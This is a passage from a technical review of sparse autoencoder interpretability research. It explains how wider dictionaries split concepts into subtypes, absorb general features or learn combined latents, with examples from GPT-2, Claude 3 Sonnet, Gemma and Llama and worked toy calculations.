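The last column shows how well GPT-2 predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. 0% is GPT-2's performance with those activations set to zero, and 100% is its normal performance.

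All eight SAEs have the same sparsity penalty, but L0 rises by 12% at the first doubling. The early rows therefore don't isolate the effect of width, because more active latents would reduce the error even in a dictionary of fixed width. From 6,144 latents onwards, L0 barely changes and the error still falls by 30%, which is cleaner evidence that width itself helps. The returns shrink, from an 18% drop in error at the first doubling to 6% at the last. The narrowest SAE recovers most of the prediction loss, and 128 times as many latents recover only 6.5 percentage points more.

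### Is a third of the dictionary novel?

Leask and colleagues counted 657 of 1,536 latents, or 43%, as novel after the first doubling of dictionary width. Summaries of this work commonly put the share at about a third for a doubling. The paper charts the share separately for each pair of widths and does not give a third as a general rule, so that figure may fit another pair or an average over several.

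The percentage of novel latents is also easy to misread because it is a share of the whole wider dictionary, not of the added latents. If every old latent kept exactly one counterpart after a doubling, half of the wider dictionary would be novel. At the first doubling, 879 of the wider SAE's latents are reconstruction latents, meaning they match something among the 768 narrow ones. There are only 1.14 of them per narrow latent, which leaves little room for splitting. If every narrow latent has a counterpart, only 111 of the 768 added latents are finer versions of old ones, and the other 657 represent new directions. If a third of the wider dictionary were novel, 256 of the added latents would be finer versions, and the other two thirds would still represent new directions.

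Some of these new directions would have appeared without any change in width. Leask and colleagues trained two SAEs of 3,072 latents from different random initializations and found that 94% of latents in one had a match in the other at the same cutoff. The remaining 6% would count as novel even though both dictionaries are the same width. At that rate, a 1,536-latent SAE would have about 90 such latents, so most of the 657 would still remain after subtracting them.

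The correction could be much larger in other models. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds shared only 30% of their latents. Its matching rule differs from the one used in stitching, so the figures are not directly comparable.

The novel share also depends on the ratio of the two widths, so a figure such as a third means little unless the ratio is stated. If a dictionary grew sixteenfold and every old latent kept exactly one counterpart, about 94% of the wider dictionary would be novel, compared with half at a doubling. If only 75% were novel after sixteenfold growth, there would be an average of four reconstruction latents for each latent in the narrower dictionary. The novel share could therefore be higher than at the first GPT-2 doubling even with much more splitting.

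### Finer neighbourhoods and rarer concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, all much larger than the GPT-2 ones, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. To see what changed with width, they picked a latent and looked across all three dictionaries for the latents whose decoder directions had the highest cosine similarity to its own.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" reports that latents for other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio, lie near a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. Latents for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further from it, and those for tourist attractions in other parts of the world are further still. The single San Francisco latent in the 1-million-latent dictionary splits into two in the 4-million one and eleven in the 34-million one, each more specific than the original.

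The same neighbourhood also contains latents that did not come from splitting. The two wider dictionaries have a group of latents for earthquakes there, while the narrowest has none, and even its nearest latents seem unrelated to earthquakes. Templeton and colleagues picked this example by hand and did not count how often latents in the wider dictionaries come from splitting and how often they represent new concepts.

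"Scaling Monosemanticity" measured coverage more systematically by testing whether its dictionaries had latents for particular concepts. The researchers gave Claude a prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude then wrote a description of each latent, and a person judged whether the concept was the most important part of any description.

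Coverage rose with width but remained incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, yet the widest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. This test has an advantage over stitching because its standard is the information in the model's own answers, not a wider dictionary.

Whether a concept gets its own latent depends strongly on how often it occurs in text. Almost all chemical elements that appear often in the training data have one, while rarely mentioned elements do not. Templeton and colleagues found the same relationship for cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 concepts in each category. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens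 would need roughly a billion live latents to have that chance.

The widest dictionary had far fewer live latents than its stated width. About 65% of its latents were dead, compared with 35% in the middle dictionary and 2% in the narrowest, so only about 12 million were live. It was 32 times as wide as the narrowest dictionary but had only about 11 times as many live latents. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so some of the dead latents may be active only very rarely. They expect better training to reduce the number of dead latents.

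According to the frequency rule, novel latents mostly represent concepts too rare to get a latent in a smaller dictionary. This agrees with the theory of Peng and colleagues, in which SAEs recover concepts from most to least common in the training data as they get wider. The rule doesn't explain why frequency matters. The SAEs' training text closely resembles Claude's, so a rare element may lack a latent because it appeared too seldom in the SAE's training text, which would be a fault of the dictionary, or because Claude represents it less distinctly, which would not.

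The frequencies are approximate because Templeton and colleagues counted each name wherever it appeared as a separate word, so the count for the element lead includes every use of the verb "lead".

### Wider dictionaries for Gemma and Llama

In the GPT-2 series, L0 changes along with width. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) largely avoided this problem by training each width at several levels of sparsity, so SAEs of different widths can be compared at the same L0. The widths run from about 16,000 to 524,000 latents, doubling at each step, for one middle layer in each of two Gemma 2 models. At a given L0, wider SAEs reconstruct better, and substituting their reconstructions harms the model's predictions less. However, the narrowest SAEs were trained on 4 billion tokens and the others on 8 billion, so some of the improvement from the first doubling may be due to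 longer training.

If a wider SAE reconstructs better at equal sparsity, the improvement does not necessarily come from new features. Lieberum and colleagues warn that the sparsity penalty may encourage wide SAEs to learn frequent combinations of existing features instead. They list as an open problem how much a narrower SAE misses and how much this matters in practice.

They also found that most latents become less active as width grows. With L0 held fixed, average activity has to fall, because the average latent is active on a fraction of tokens equal to L0 divided by the width. At an L0 of 50, that is about one token in 330 for the narrowest dictionary and one in 10,500 for the widest. The average would fall by the same amount if every new latent were a child of an old one, so the drop alone is not evidence that wide dictionaries capture rarer concepts.

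He, Shu and colleagues (2024) conclude more firmly in *Llama Scope* that wider SAEs learn entirely new features. They trained 256 SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B, with about 32,000 or 128,000 latents each. Their evidence comes from one group of similar latents. They started with a latent for historical events that harmed humanity, then collected the most similar latents from two narrow SAEs and one wide SAE, 36 in total. The wide SAE has a latent that is active only on Brexit, while the most similar latent in the narrow SAEs covers historical movements in general.

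The Brexit latent could still be a product of splitting, with the broad latent for historical movements as its parent. He et al. argue that it is more than a combination of latents from the narrow SAE, but they did not insert it into that SAE to see whether the error fell. The earthquake latents in Claude are a better example of new information, because the narrowest dictionary had nothing related nearby.

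Their analysis does help with judging whether two latents are close enough to be neighbours. They note that there is no principled cutoff, so they compare their latents with random directions in the same space. The highest cosine between any two random directions was about 0.1, whereas the least similar pair among their 36 latents had a cosine of 0.28. A cosine well below the stitching cutoffs can therefore still indicate a real relationship, and a "novel" latent may still be related to something in the narrower dictionary.

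### Do novel latents show that narrow dictionaries are incomplete?

Leask and colleagues infer from novel latents that smaller SAEs are incomplete. Every SAE in the study is incomplete in the weak sense that it leaves some error. The stronger claim is that part of a narrow SAE's error comes from things it does not represent at all, not just from representing everything a little too coarsely.

A low cosine similarity alone doesn't show that a latent in the wider SAE carries new information. Cosine similarity compares it with the narrow SAE's latents one at a time, but several of those latents together could represent the same thing. Templeton and colleagues make this point about concepts missing from their own dictionaries. For example, a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. Similarly, a London borough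 without its own latent may still be recoverable from a combination of others.

The insertion test is more informative. If a combination of narrow latents already supplied most of what the new latent adds, inserting it would count that contribution twice and increase the error. When the error falls, the narrow SAE's reconstruction was missing more than half of that contribution, on average. For most of the 657 latents, this is good evidence that the narrow SAE omitted something.

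The stitching result is weaker evidence that the smaller SAE's limited width causes the omission. The almost 10% reduction in error came with a higher L0, and a 768-latent SAE trained with a weaker sparsity penalty would also have more active latents and a lower error. A fair test would compare the stitched SAE with one of the original width trained to the same L0. The seed control counts unmatched latents between two SAEs of equal width, but doesn't show whether inserting those latents would also reduce the error. If it would, the reduction from stitching could be partly due to differences between the errors of separately trained SAEs.

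Gerasimov and colleagues give some reason to expect this effect to be small. In their experiments, most of the useful signal was in latents that recurred across seeds, and the others had little individual effect on reconstruction or prediction. Novel latents that appear in several wide SAEs and reduce the error each time would therefore be much better evidence of new information than those from a single run.

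A new latent could improve the reconstruction by capturing information the smaller dictionary missed, yet not correspond to a separate feature of the network. It might represent a combination of properties, a possibility Leask and colleagues investigated by training another SAE on the decoder directions of a wide one. It might also cover a small part of a continuous feature. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) warns that SAEs can reduce their loss by tiling such features with many latents, possibly at the expense of rarer features.

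The cutoff makes any count more uncertain. Shi and colleagues point out that stitching applies a cutoff to a continuous range of cosine similarities, with no natural boundary between novel and reconstruction latents. The experiments also cover only two language models, and none of the dictionaries is nearly as wide as those for Claude.

Narrow SAEs do omit information that wider ones capture, and the London boroughs example suggests that this remains true at 34 million latents. But *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes error as a power law in width plus a constant, which implies that some error would remain however wide the dictionary became. According to Shi and colleagues' account of that work, the contexts that a narrow SAE reconstructs badly are largely the ones that a wider SAE also reconstructs badly.

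## Why a sparsity penalty divides a general concept into its subtypes

When a concept has subtypes, the training loss is enough to explain why a wider dictionary divides it. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet's narrowest dictionary had one San Francisco latent, and its widest had eleven. Missing concepts do not explain this increase, since the narrowest dictionary already had a latent for the city.

### One parent and four subtypes

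Suppose a network represents punctuation marks with a direction $p$ and adds a second direction for the kind of mark: $s_1$ for commas, $s_2$ for full stops, $s_3$ for question marks and $s_4$ for exclamation marks. All five directions have length one and are at right angles to each other. Every punctuation token produces one of four activation vectors, $x_i = p + s_i$. To simplify the calculations, assume that the four marks are equally common and that punctuation is rare enough for the offset $b_d$ to stay near zero.

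If the dictionary has only one latent to spare for punctuation, the latent does best by pointing at the average of the four vectors:

$$m = p + \tfrac14(s_1 + s_2 + s_3 + s_4)$$

This vector has length $\sqrt{1.25}$, or about 1.12, so the latent has an activation of 1.12 on every punctuation mark. It reconstructs $p$ in full but mixes the four subtypes equally. On a comma, the reconstruction contains a quarter of each subtype vector instead of all of $s_1$ and none of the others, so the squared error is $(3/4)^2 + 3 \times (1/4)^2 = 0.75$.

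With four latents, each latent's direction can match one kind of input. The comma latent has direction $(p + s_1)/\sqrt2$ and reconstructs a comma exactly with an activation of $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. An ordinary encoder can activate only the correct latent for each input. For the comma latent, it takes the dot product of the input with $p + s_1$, which is 2 for a comma and 1 for every other mark, so with a threshold of 1 the latent activates only on commas.

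A third dictionary has one latent for $p$ and one for each $s_i$, matching how this network was set up. Every punctuation mark activates two of the five latents, each with strength 1.

| Latents for punctuation | Squared error | Active latents | L1 cost | Loss at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One broad latent | 0.75 | 1 | 1.12 | 1.31 |
| Four subtype latents | 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Parent and four subtype latents | 0 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

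(Training would shrink the activations slightly below these values, which lowers the losses but leaves their order the same.)

Keeping the parent latent raises the L1 penalty from 1.41 to 2 without reducing the error, so the loss is lower when the dictionary has no latent for punctuation in general. No other exact reconstruction has a lower penalty, because decoder directions have length one. The activations that reconstruct a vector of length 1.41 must therefore add up to at least 1.41, and a single latent pointing in the vector's direction achieves that minimum.

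The result in the example holds for any strengths, as Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *C2R*. If the parent contributes $a$ and the subtype $b$, the L1 penalty is $a + b$ for separate latents and $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$, which is always less, for one combined latent. The same choice arises in a TopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty, because separate latents use two of its $k$ places on each input and a combined latent uses one. The other place can then help reconstruct something else. Jin and colleagues trace the problem to these objectives measuring sparsity one input at a time, so the loss does not reward an SAE for using the same latent on a comma and on a question mark.

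The example also reproduces the geometry of splitting. Each subtype latent has a cosine of 0.79 with the original broad latent ($1.25 / (1.41 \times 1.12)$) and of 0.5 with each sibling. Stitching would therefore class all four as reconstruction latents at the cutoff of 0.7 that Leask and colleagues used for GPT-2. The insertion test gives the same result. Adding the comma latent to the narrow dictionary alongside the broad one raises the error on commas from 0.75 to 1.25, because the reconstruction then includes $p$ twice. But the classification depends on the strength of the subtypes. If the subtype directions were 1.5 times as long, the cosine with the broad latent would be 0.69 and all four subtype latents would be classed as novel.

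### Common subtypes before rare features

With two or three punctuation latents, the best dictionary groups the marks, for instance with one latent for commas and full stops and another for the other two. Each extra latent lowers the average error on punctuation by 0.25, which lets us estimate roughly when a dictionary will split a concept and when it will add a new one. If 4% of tokens are punctuation marks, an extra punctuation latent lowers the average error over all tokens by 0.01. A latent for a missing feature of length one, active on 0.5% of tokens, lowers it by at most 0.005. Ignoring the penalty, the dictionary therefore reduces error more by finishing the split of punctuation before it represents the missing feature.

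Till made this argument in *Do sparse autoencoders find true features* (2024), before the proofs existed. In Till's example, a network has two common features that often occur together and a third that is rare. An SAE with three latents may use one for each common feature alone and one for the pair, leaving out the rare feature, because the lower sparsity penalty on the frequent pair outweighs the error on the rare feature. Till explained Bricken and colleagues' latents for "the" the same way, arguing that a narrow dictionary has room only for common combinations, such as "the" in mathematical prose, while a wider one also has room for rarer ones, such as "the" in topology.

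Till concluded that splitting is unlikely to reflect the network's true features and proposed testing this by adding a penalty for similar decoder directions. If the network's features do form tight clusters, the penalty should make reconstruction much worse. A reader who tried it on a one-layer model, with 8,192 latents, reported that the reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828 at about the same L0. That fits Till's view, but it was one quick run, and the penalty discouraged similar directions without ruling them out.

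The punctuation example makes splitting look tidier than it would be in practice, partly because it assumes that parent and subtype always have the same relative strength. If $p$ were sometimes strong and sometimes weak on commas, a single comma latent could not match every case, and the SAE would need either a second active latent or several comma latents for different proportions.

The other is that only one subtype occurs at a time. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, work out what happens when an input contains $k$ subtypes of the same parent, each adding $p$ plus a subtype direction of length $\alpha$. They charge a fixed penalty λ for every active latent. A single latent for the parent costs λ and leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$, while $k$ subtype latents cost $k\lambda$ and leave none. The parent latent alone is cheaper only if

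$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With one subtype per input, no penalty is high enough, because both options use one active latent and only the subtype latent is exact. With two subtypes and $\alpha = 1$, the broad latent wins once λ exceeds 2. A token is never both a comma and a question mark, so punctuation should split readily. Topics that often overlap within a passage have a better chance of keeping a broad latent, at least under a heavy penalty. (The calculation compares only these two options, and *HiPACE* uses the word "absorption" for the single-latent outcome, which is not its usual meaning.)

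### Why a strict child makes its parent unstable

Training cannot settle on the five-latent dictionary, even though it has no error. The table does not show this, because it compares only finished dictionaries. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows it by deriving a condition that every local minimum of the loss must meet and that the five-latent dictionary fails.

Divide each latent's activation by its average over all inputs, so that $u_k(x) = f_k(x) / \text{mean}(f_k)$. For every latent $j$, the condition is

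$$\big(1 - d_j \cdot d_k\big)_{k \neq j} \;\in\; \operatorname{conv}\Big\{ \big(u_k(x)\big)_{k \neq j} \;:\; f_j(x) = 0 \Big\}$$

The left side lists one number for each other latent $k$: 0 if $k$ has the same direction as $j$, 1 if the two are at right angles, and 2 if they are opposite. The right side is the convex hull (conv) of the other latents' activations on all inputs where $j$ is off, which is the set of all weighted averages of those activations. The condition requires the other latents' activations to range widely enough while $j$ is off, and the range has to be wider the less their directions resemble that of $j$.

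For a single pair of latents that are sometimes both off, the condition becomes a simple inequality:

$$1 - d_j \cdot d_k \;\le\; \max_{x \,:\, f_j(x) = 0} u_k(x)$$

Sibling latents easily meet the condition. The comma and question-mark latents have a cosine of 0.5, so the left side is 0.5. The comma latent's activation reaches 1.41 while the question-mark latent is off. If commas are 1% of tokens, the comma latent's average activation is 0.0141, so the right side is 1.41 / 0.0141 = 100.

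A parent latent for $p$ and a child latent for $s_1$ do not satisfy the inequality. Their directions are orthogonal, so the left side is 1. The child is never active when the parent is off, so the right side is 0. They could satisfy the inequality only if they had the same direction, but then they would no longer be parent and child.

A series of small steps shows the instability. On a comma, the parent and child latents each start with an activation of 1. If the parent drops to 0.9, the child's direction can tilt slightly towards $p$ to supply the missing 0.1. The child then contributes $s_1 + 0.1p$, which has a length of 1.005. The reconstruction is still exact, but the L1 penalty falls from 2 to 1.905. Further steps reduce the penalty until the parent is off for commas and the child has an activation of 1.41.

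This works only because the child never occurs without the parent. If $s_1$ sometimes appeared without $p$, the tilted latent would wrongly add some $p$, and the parent latent could not subtract it because activations cannot be negative. The resulting error can outweigh the reduction in the sparsity penalty and keep the latent from tilting.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) shows the same process in SAEs trained on artificial data with four features at right angles. One feature was present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. An SAE with four latents recovered the features perfectly when they all occurred independently. But when one of the rare features occurred only together with the common one, the common feature's latent switched off on inputs containing both, and the rare feature's latent combined both features' directions.

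The effect weakens gradually as the nesting becomes less strict. When the rare feature appeared without the common one 5% of the time, the common feature's latent still activated on inputs with both features, but at 0.67 instead of 1.

Chanin and colleagues also prove that, for an SAE with a ReLU encoder, shifting the parent's contribution into the child lowers the penalty. In their proof, the L1 penalty on inputs with both features falls from 2 to 1 because the child's decoder direction may grow longer than one. With directions of fixed length, it still falls, but only to 1.41. Shi and colleagues add that the proof follows a single path between two dictionaries and does not establish that the dictionary at the end of that path is the best possible one. Dorrell's condition is necessary but not sufficient, and it applies to an idealised SAE with no encoder, whose activations can take any non-negative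 values.

### The condition in a GPT-2 dictionary

If real SAEs come close to this ideal, they should contain no strict parent-child pairs. Dorrell checked a public SAE with 24,576 latents, trained with an L1 penalty on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. On text from the collection used in training, about 3,700 latents were active on more than 0.5% of tokens. None of the 14 million ordered pairs they form violated the inequality. Dorrell then included less active latents, which raised the total to 77 million pairs, and again found no violations.

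The result is less impressive than the number of pairs suggests, because the right side of the inequality is a maximum and one token can be enough to pass. A latent active on 0.5% of tokens has an average of roughly 0.5% of its usual strength. If it is at right angles to its parent, it passes by being active once without the parent, at one two-hundredth of its usual strength. The check therefore rules out strict nesting, but a child that accompanies its parent 99% of the time could pass. For the same reason, it does not conflict with the feature families that O'Neill and colleagues found, where a link requires only a 10% overlap. (Their SAEs were also of the TopK type, which the derivation does not cover.)

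Dorrell ran the same SAE on other text and showed that the test can fail. English Wikipedia produced no violating pairs, but French Wikipedia, German Wikipedia and computer code all did. In English text, one latent responds to foreign words such as "résumé" and is almost always off when certain latents for English grammar are on. In French text, it is active whenever a latent for "as" and "like" is active, which makes it look like that latent's parent. In Python code, a latent for stray spaces also looked like the parent of a latent for islands and beaches, though the two were never active together in the ordinary English text that Dorrell checked.

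These pairs arise because the SAE's latents no longer fit the text, so they are not evidence of how GPT-2 organises concepts. They show that latents can appear nested on one collection of text and be nearly unrelated on another.

### Splitting and absorption in the first-letter task

In the five-latent punctuation dictionary, every mark has its own subtype latent, so the parent latent can switch off on all of them and disappear. If the text also contains semicolons, which produce $p$ alone, the parent latent remains but fires only on semicolons. Its direction is pure punctuation, so a person who looked at it might be surprised that the latent doesn't fire on commas. This is feature absorption, which Dorrell describes as splitting in which one of the subtypes is "none of the others".

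The loss does not distinguish a clean split from absorption, but the difference matters a lot to anyone interpreting the dictionary. *Tree SAE* (2026) illustrates absorption with a latent for female names that does not activate on "Lily" because another latent represents that name instead. A clean split leaves no general latent that could mislead a reader in this way.

Chanin and colleagues studied both in Gemma 2 2B by prompting it for the first letter of a word. The task is convenient because the right answer is known for every token and the model is good at it. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the model's activations, to detect words beginning with that letter. They then looked for SAE latents that detected the same words, using the public Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

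To detect splitting, they trained further probes that could use only the $k$ most useful latents, and increased $k$ one at a time. They scored each probe by F1, which combines the share of its positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and has a maximum of 1. A second latent should hardly raise F1 if the letter has a single latent, but should raise it a lot if the concept has split in two, because the second latent covers cases that the first misses. They counted a split whenever one more latent raised F1 by more than 0.03.

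In one layer-0 SAE, adding a second latent to the probe raised the score for "L" by about 0.08, and each further latent raised it by less than 0.01. One of the two latents responds to tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and the other to tokens that start with a capital "L". For "N", no additional latent raised the score by as much as 0.01, so "N" had not split. Across the SAEs, splits were more common at lower L0. This fits the arithmetic, since an SAE with fewer active latents gains more from representing a parent and a subtype together.

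The method finds splits within one dictionary, so it needs no narrower SAE for comparison and no rule for matching latents. But a person has to name the concept in advance, and the method misses very fine splits. A concept divided among a hundred latents might gain less than 0.01 from each, and would look as unsplit as "N".

Chanin and colleagues do not consider the split of "L" a problem. Both latents are easy to find and understand, and together they cover the letter. For some purposes, a separate latent for capitals may be more useful than one for both capitals and lowercase.

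A layer-3 SAE has a latent that detects words starting with "S" with an F1 of 0.81. In a sample prompt, it was active on every "S" word except "short", where a latent that responds to variants of "short" was active instead. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for "S", about a fifth of the main latent's, but it was about five times as active on "short" as the main latent is on other "S" words. It therefore supplied a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

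Chanin and colleagues set the "short" latent to zero to check that the model relied on this. The model's score for the correct letter, relative to the average of the other letters, fell by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. They then removed only the part of the latent's direction that lay along the probe for "S", after which the latent had no significant effect. The information about the first letter had moved into a latent that appears to be about one word.

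The case shows why absorption does more damage than a clean split. Someone who wants every word beginning with "L" can combine two latents. Someone who uses the "S" latent has no warning that "short" is missing, and would have to search the dictionary for an unknown number of single-word latents to fill the gaps. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones, so widening the dictionary does not bring the general latent back. (Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of several sizes together, are one attempt to preserve it.)

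### Different networks with the same activations

In the punctuation example, the network adds $p$ on every punctuation mark, but the best dictionary of four latents has no latent for $p$. Each of its four subtype latents has a cosine of 0.71 with $p$. The absence of a general latent from a wide dictionary is therefore no evidence that the network lacks the general concept. The same can be true in real models. In every Gemma Scope SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, the best single latent for a letter did worse on average than the linear probe, so Gemma's activations held information about first letters that no single latent captured.

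A split of this kind is a sign of some variation within the concept that the broad latent missed. Four latents beat one only because the four marks produce different vectors. If they all produced the same vector, one latent would reconstruct it perfectly and splitting it would gain nothing. But the variation need not be a feature, since random scatter was enough to make splitting beneficial in the artificial data of Makelov and colleagues.

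Training an SAE also cannot show whether the network keeps parent and subtype separate. A second network could have no direction for punctuation in general, but four features, one per mark, with directions $(p + s_i)/\sqrt2$ and a strength of 1.41. Its activations would be identical to those of the first network, so any SAE would have the same loss on both. The second network fits Bricken and colleagues' conjecture of clustered features, and the first fits Till's account. To tell them apart, researchers would need inputs on which the parts occur separately, or evidence about what later layers do with each direction.

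Such evidence is scarce even for well-studied behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe work by Makelov and colleagues on a task in which GPT-2 small has to work out which of two people receives something. In that work, one two-valued property concerning the position of the names was spread over at least ten latents. Each was active on a small, mostly separate set of prompts, with no meaning a person could recognise. Shi and colleagues found no study that tests whether the ten latents do different things in the model.

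## How independent properties become combined latents

The properties in the punctuation example are nested, because every comma is a punctuation mark. Many properties are not nested like this. For example, a blue shape can be a circle, and a square can be red. A wide SAE may still learn a single latent for blue squares. This is called a composed latent because it represents a combination of separate properties. The sparsity penalty favours it for the same reason it favours subtypes.

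### Colours and shapes

Leask and colleagues illustrate composition with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Suppose each of the six properties has its own unit vector, the six vectors are at right angles to one another, and every input is a single coloured shape. A blue square then produces the activation vector $c_{\text{blue}} + s_{\text{square}}$.

An SAE with six latents, one per property, reconstructs every input exactly with two active latents. An SAE with nine latents, one per combination, does so with only one. The L1 penalty falls from 2 to $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41, the same reduction as in the punctuation example. Both reconstructions are exact, so the nine latents hold no information that the six lacked.

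| Properties | Separate latents | Combined latents | L1 cost, separate | L1 cost, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 colours, 3 shapes | 6 | 9 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 10 colours, 10 shapes | 20 | 100 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 10 colours, 10 shapes, 10 sizes | 30 | 1,000 | 3 | 1.73 |

Combined latents lower the loss on each input by the same amount with ten colours and ten shapes as with three of each, but they require 80 extra latents instead of three. Those extra latents might lower the loss more if they represented properties the dictionary lacks entirely. At λ = 0.5, a "blue square" latent lowers the loss on blue squares by about 0.3. A latent for a missing property removes an error of 1 and adds a penalty of 0.5, so it lowers the loss by 0.5 wherever that property occurs. The "blue square" latent is the better addition only if blue squares are at least 1.7 times as common as the missing property. At λ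 = 0.1, they would have to be about 15 times as common, so a heavy sparsity penalty encourages composition much more than a light one.

The direction of the "blue square" latent is $(c_{\text{blue}} + s_{\text{square}})/\sqrt2$, which has a cosine of 0.71 with both "blue" and "square". It therefore has two parents, which a tree cannot show because it allows each latent only one. At the cutoff of 0.7 used for GPT-2, the links join all six narrow latents and all nine wide ones into a single group, which stitching would have to swap at once. This swap would reduce L0 from 2 to 1, so composition may explain part of the drop in L0 that swaps produce in GPT-2.

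According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, two independent properties, unlike a parent and a strict child, can keep separate latents when the dictionary's loss is minimised, because each sometimes occurs without the other. When Dorrell trained a two-latent dictionary on two sparse, independent variables, the latents stayed separate whatever the angle between their directions. Combining them lowers the loss only when the dictionary has a spare latent, since a third latent pointing at the combination can then reconstruct the same input with less total activation.

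### Do SAEs combine independent properties in practice?

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested this on a toy network. Its inputs had four features in two pairs, which we can think of as two colours and two shapes. Every input contained one feature from each pair, and the four combinations were equally common, so colour and shape were independent. The network represented the four features in two dimensions, with the colours at opposite ends of one axis and the shapes at opposite ends of the other. The researchers then trained SAEs on these two-dimensional activations.

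When the colour and shape in an input always had the same strength, the SAEs mostly learned combinations. Of five SAEs trained with one choice of settings, only one found any of the original features. When the two strengths varied independently, almost all the SAEs learned the four combinations, and more cleanly than before. Anders and colleagues then changed the data so that 75% of inputs contained one feature alone. More SAEs recovered the original features, but some still learned combinations, and no learning rate or penalty strength reliably prevented this.

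They also tried Till's proposed penalty on similar decoder directions, which did not help. The four combinations are the original four directions rotated by 45 degrees, so they are just as far apart, and the penalty is the same for both sets.

Commenters objected that this may not be a failure of the SAEs. An SAE is trained only on the activations, which don't indicate which axes the experimenters intended. In the equal-strength version, every data point lies on one of the two diagonals, so the combinations are the simplest description of the data. Anders agreed that the real features of that dataset were not the intended ones, and later doubted that this kind of dataset was the best way to study composition.

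When the strengths are independent, the average penalty is still slightly lower for diagonal latents, even though the points fill a square evenly and vary by the same amount in every direction. If the strengths are $a$ and $b$, separate latents have a penalty of $a + b$, which averages 1 when both strengths range evenly from 0 to 1. Four diagonal latents can reconstruct the same point with a penalty of $\sqrt2\,\max(a,b)$, which averages 0.94. This is a 6% reduction, compared with 29% when the strengths are equal.

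When 75% of inputs contain a single feature, the same calculation favors separate latents instead, with an average loss of 0.63 compared with 0.77 for diagonal ones. Some SAEs still learned combinations, probably because training failed to find the lower-loss solution. Till suspected this in the comments, noting that few of the SAEs trained on equal-strength data came close to the best solution for their objective, perhaps because training easily gets stuck in so few dimensions. Anders replied that larger dictionaries with more features seemed to get stuck less often.

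Anders and colleagues expected SAEs to recover the original features as the sets grow, because each combination then becomes much rarer than the features in it. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, give some support for this. They trained SAEs on artificial data with between 10 and 5,000 features, each present independently in 20% of inputs, then showed each SAE two features separately and together. If the SAE represents the features separately, the pair should activate the same latents that the two features activate on their own. If a composed latent replaces those latents, they should be inactive when the features appear together.

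In sufficiently wide SAEs, the two sets of latents agreed closely. This held even with ten features, where dictionaries of up to 100 latents had room for all 45 possible pairs. Independent features and spare latents therefore do not guarantee composition. One likely reason for the different outcome is that these features often occur without any particular partner, while most inputs in the smaller experiment were built entirely from colour-shape pairs.

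Results in language models were less clear. Bolik and colleagues took sentences such as "This is a shovel" and added up to five adjectives, as in "This is a yellow shovel". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents active on the noun should stay active. Typically, 20% to 60% of them switched off, and the loss grew with each adjective. Composed latents would produce this pattern, but the researchers did not check whether a "yellow shovel" latent had replaced the lost ones. The model's own activations on the noun may also change with the context. For the SAE the researchers examined most closely, about 60% of the latents lost in the middle layers had been detectable in an earlier layer. Feature absorption does not seem to fully explain the losses, since SAEs designed to reduce it showed a similar pattern.

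### Taking latents apart with a meta-SAE

In a language model, nobody knows the original features, so researchers cannot compare latents with them directly. Leask and colleagues instead looked for parts that the latents of a wide SAE have in common. They trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the first SAE's decoder directions. It sees no text and no activations from the language model. Its own latents, called meta-latents, describe each decoder direction as a sum of a few shared parts:

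$$d_i \approx b + \sum_j g_j(d_i)\, m_j$$

Here $m_j$ is the direction of meta-latent $j$, $g_j(d_i)$ is its activation on decoder direction $d_i$, and $b$ is a constant offset. In the colour and shape example, the training data would be the nine combined directions. A meta-SAE with six meta-latents could rebuild "blue square" as 0.71 times "blue" plus 0.71 times "square". With nine meta-latents, it could copy each direction without separating colour from shape, so a meta-SAE has to be much smaller than the dictionary it describes.

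The dictionary in the experiment was an SAE for GPT-2 small with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active on each latent's decoder direction, so the average meta-latent was active on about 85 latents.

A latent for Albert Einstein decomposes into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital "E". A rugby latent combines sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, and words starting with "R". A latent for the Android operating system combines mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities. The meta-latents for first letters are consistent with the absorption experiments, in which a latent for variants of "short" also encoded that the word begins with "S".

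The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the decoder directions, which suggests that such decompositions are more than a few lucky examples. For comparison, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of a random vector in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, although trained meta-latents would do somewhat better.

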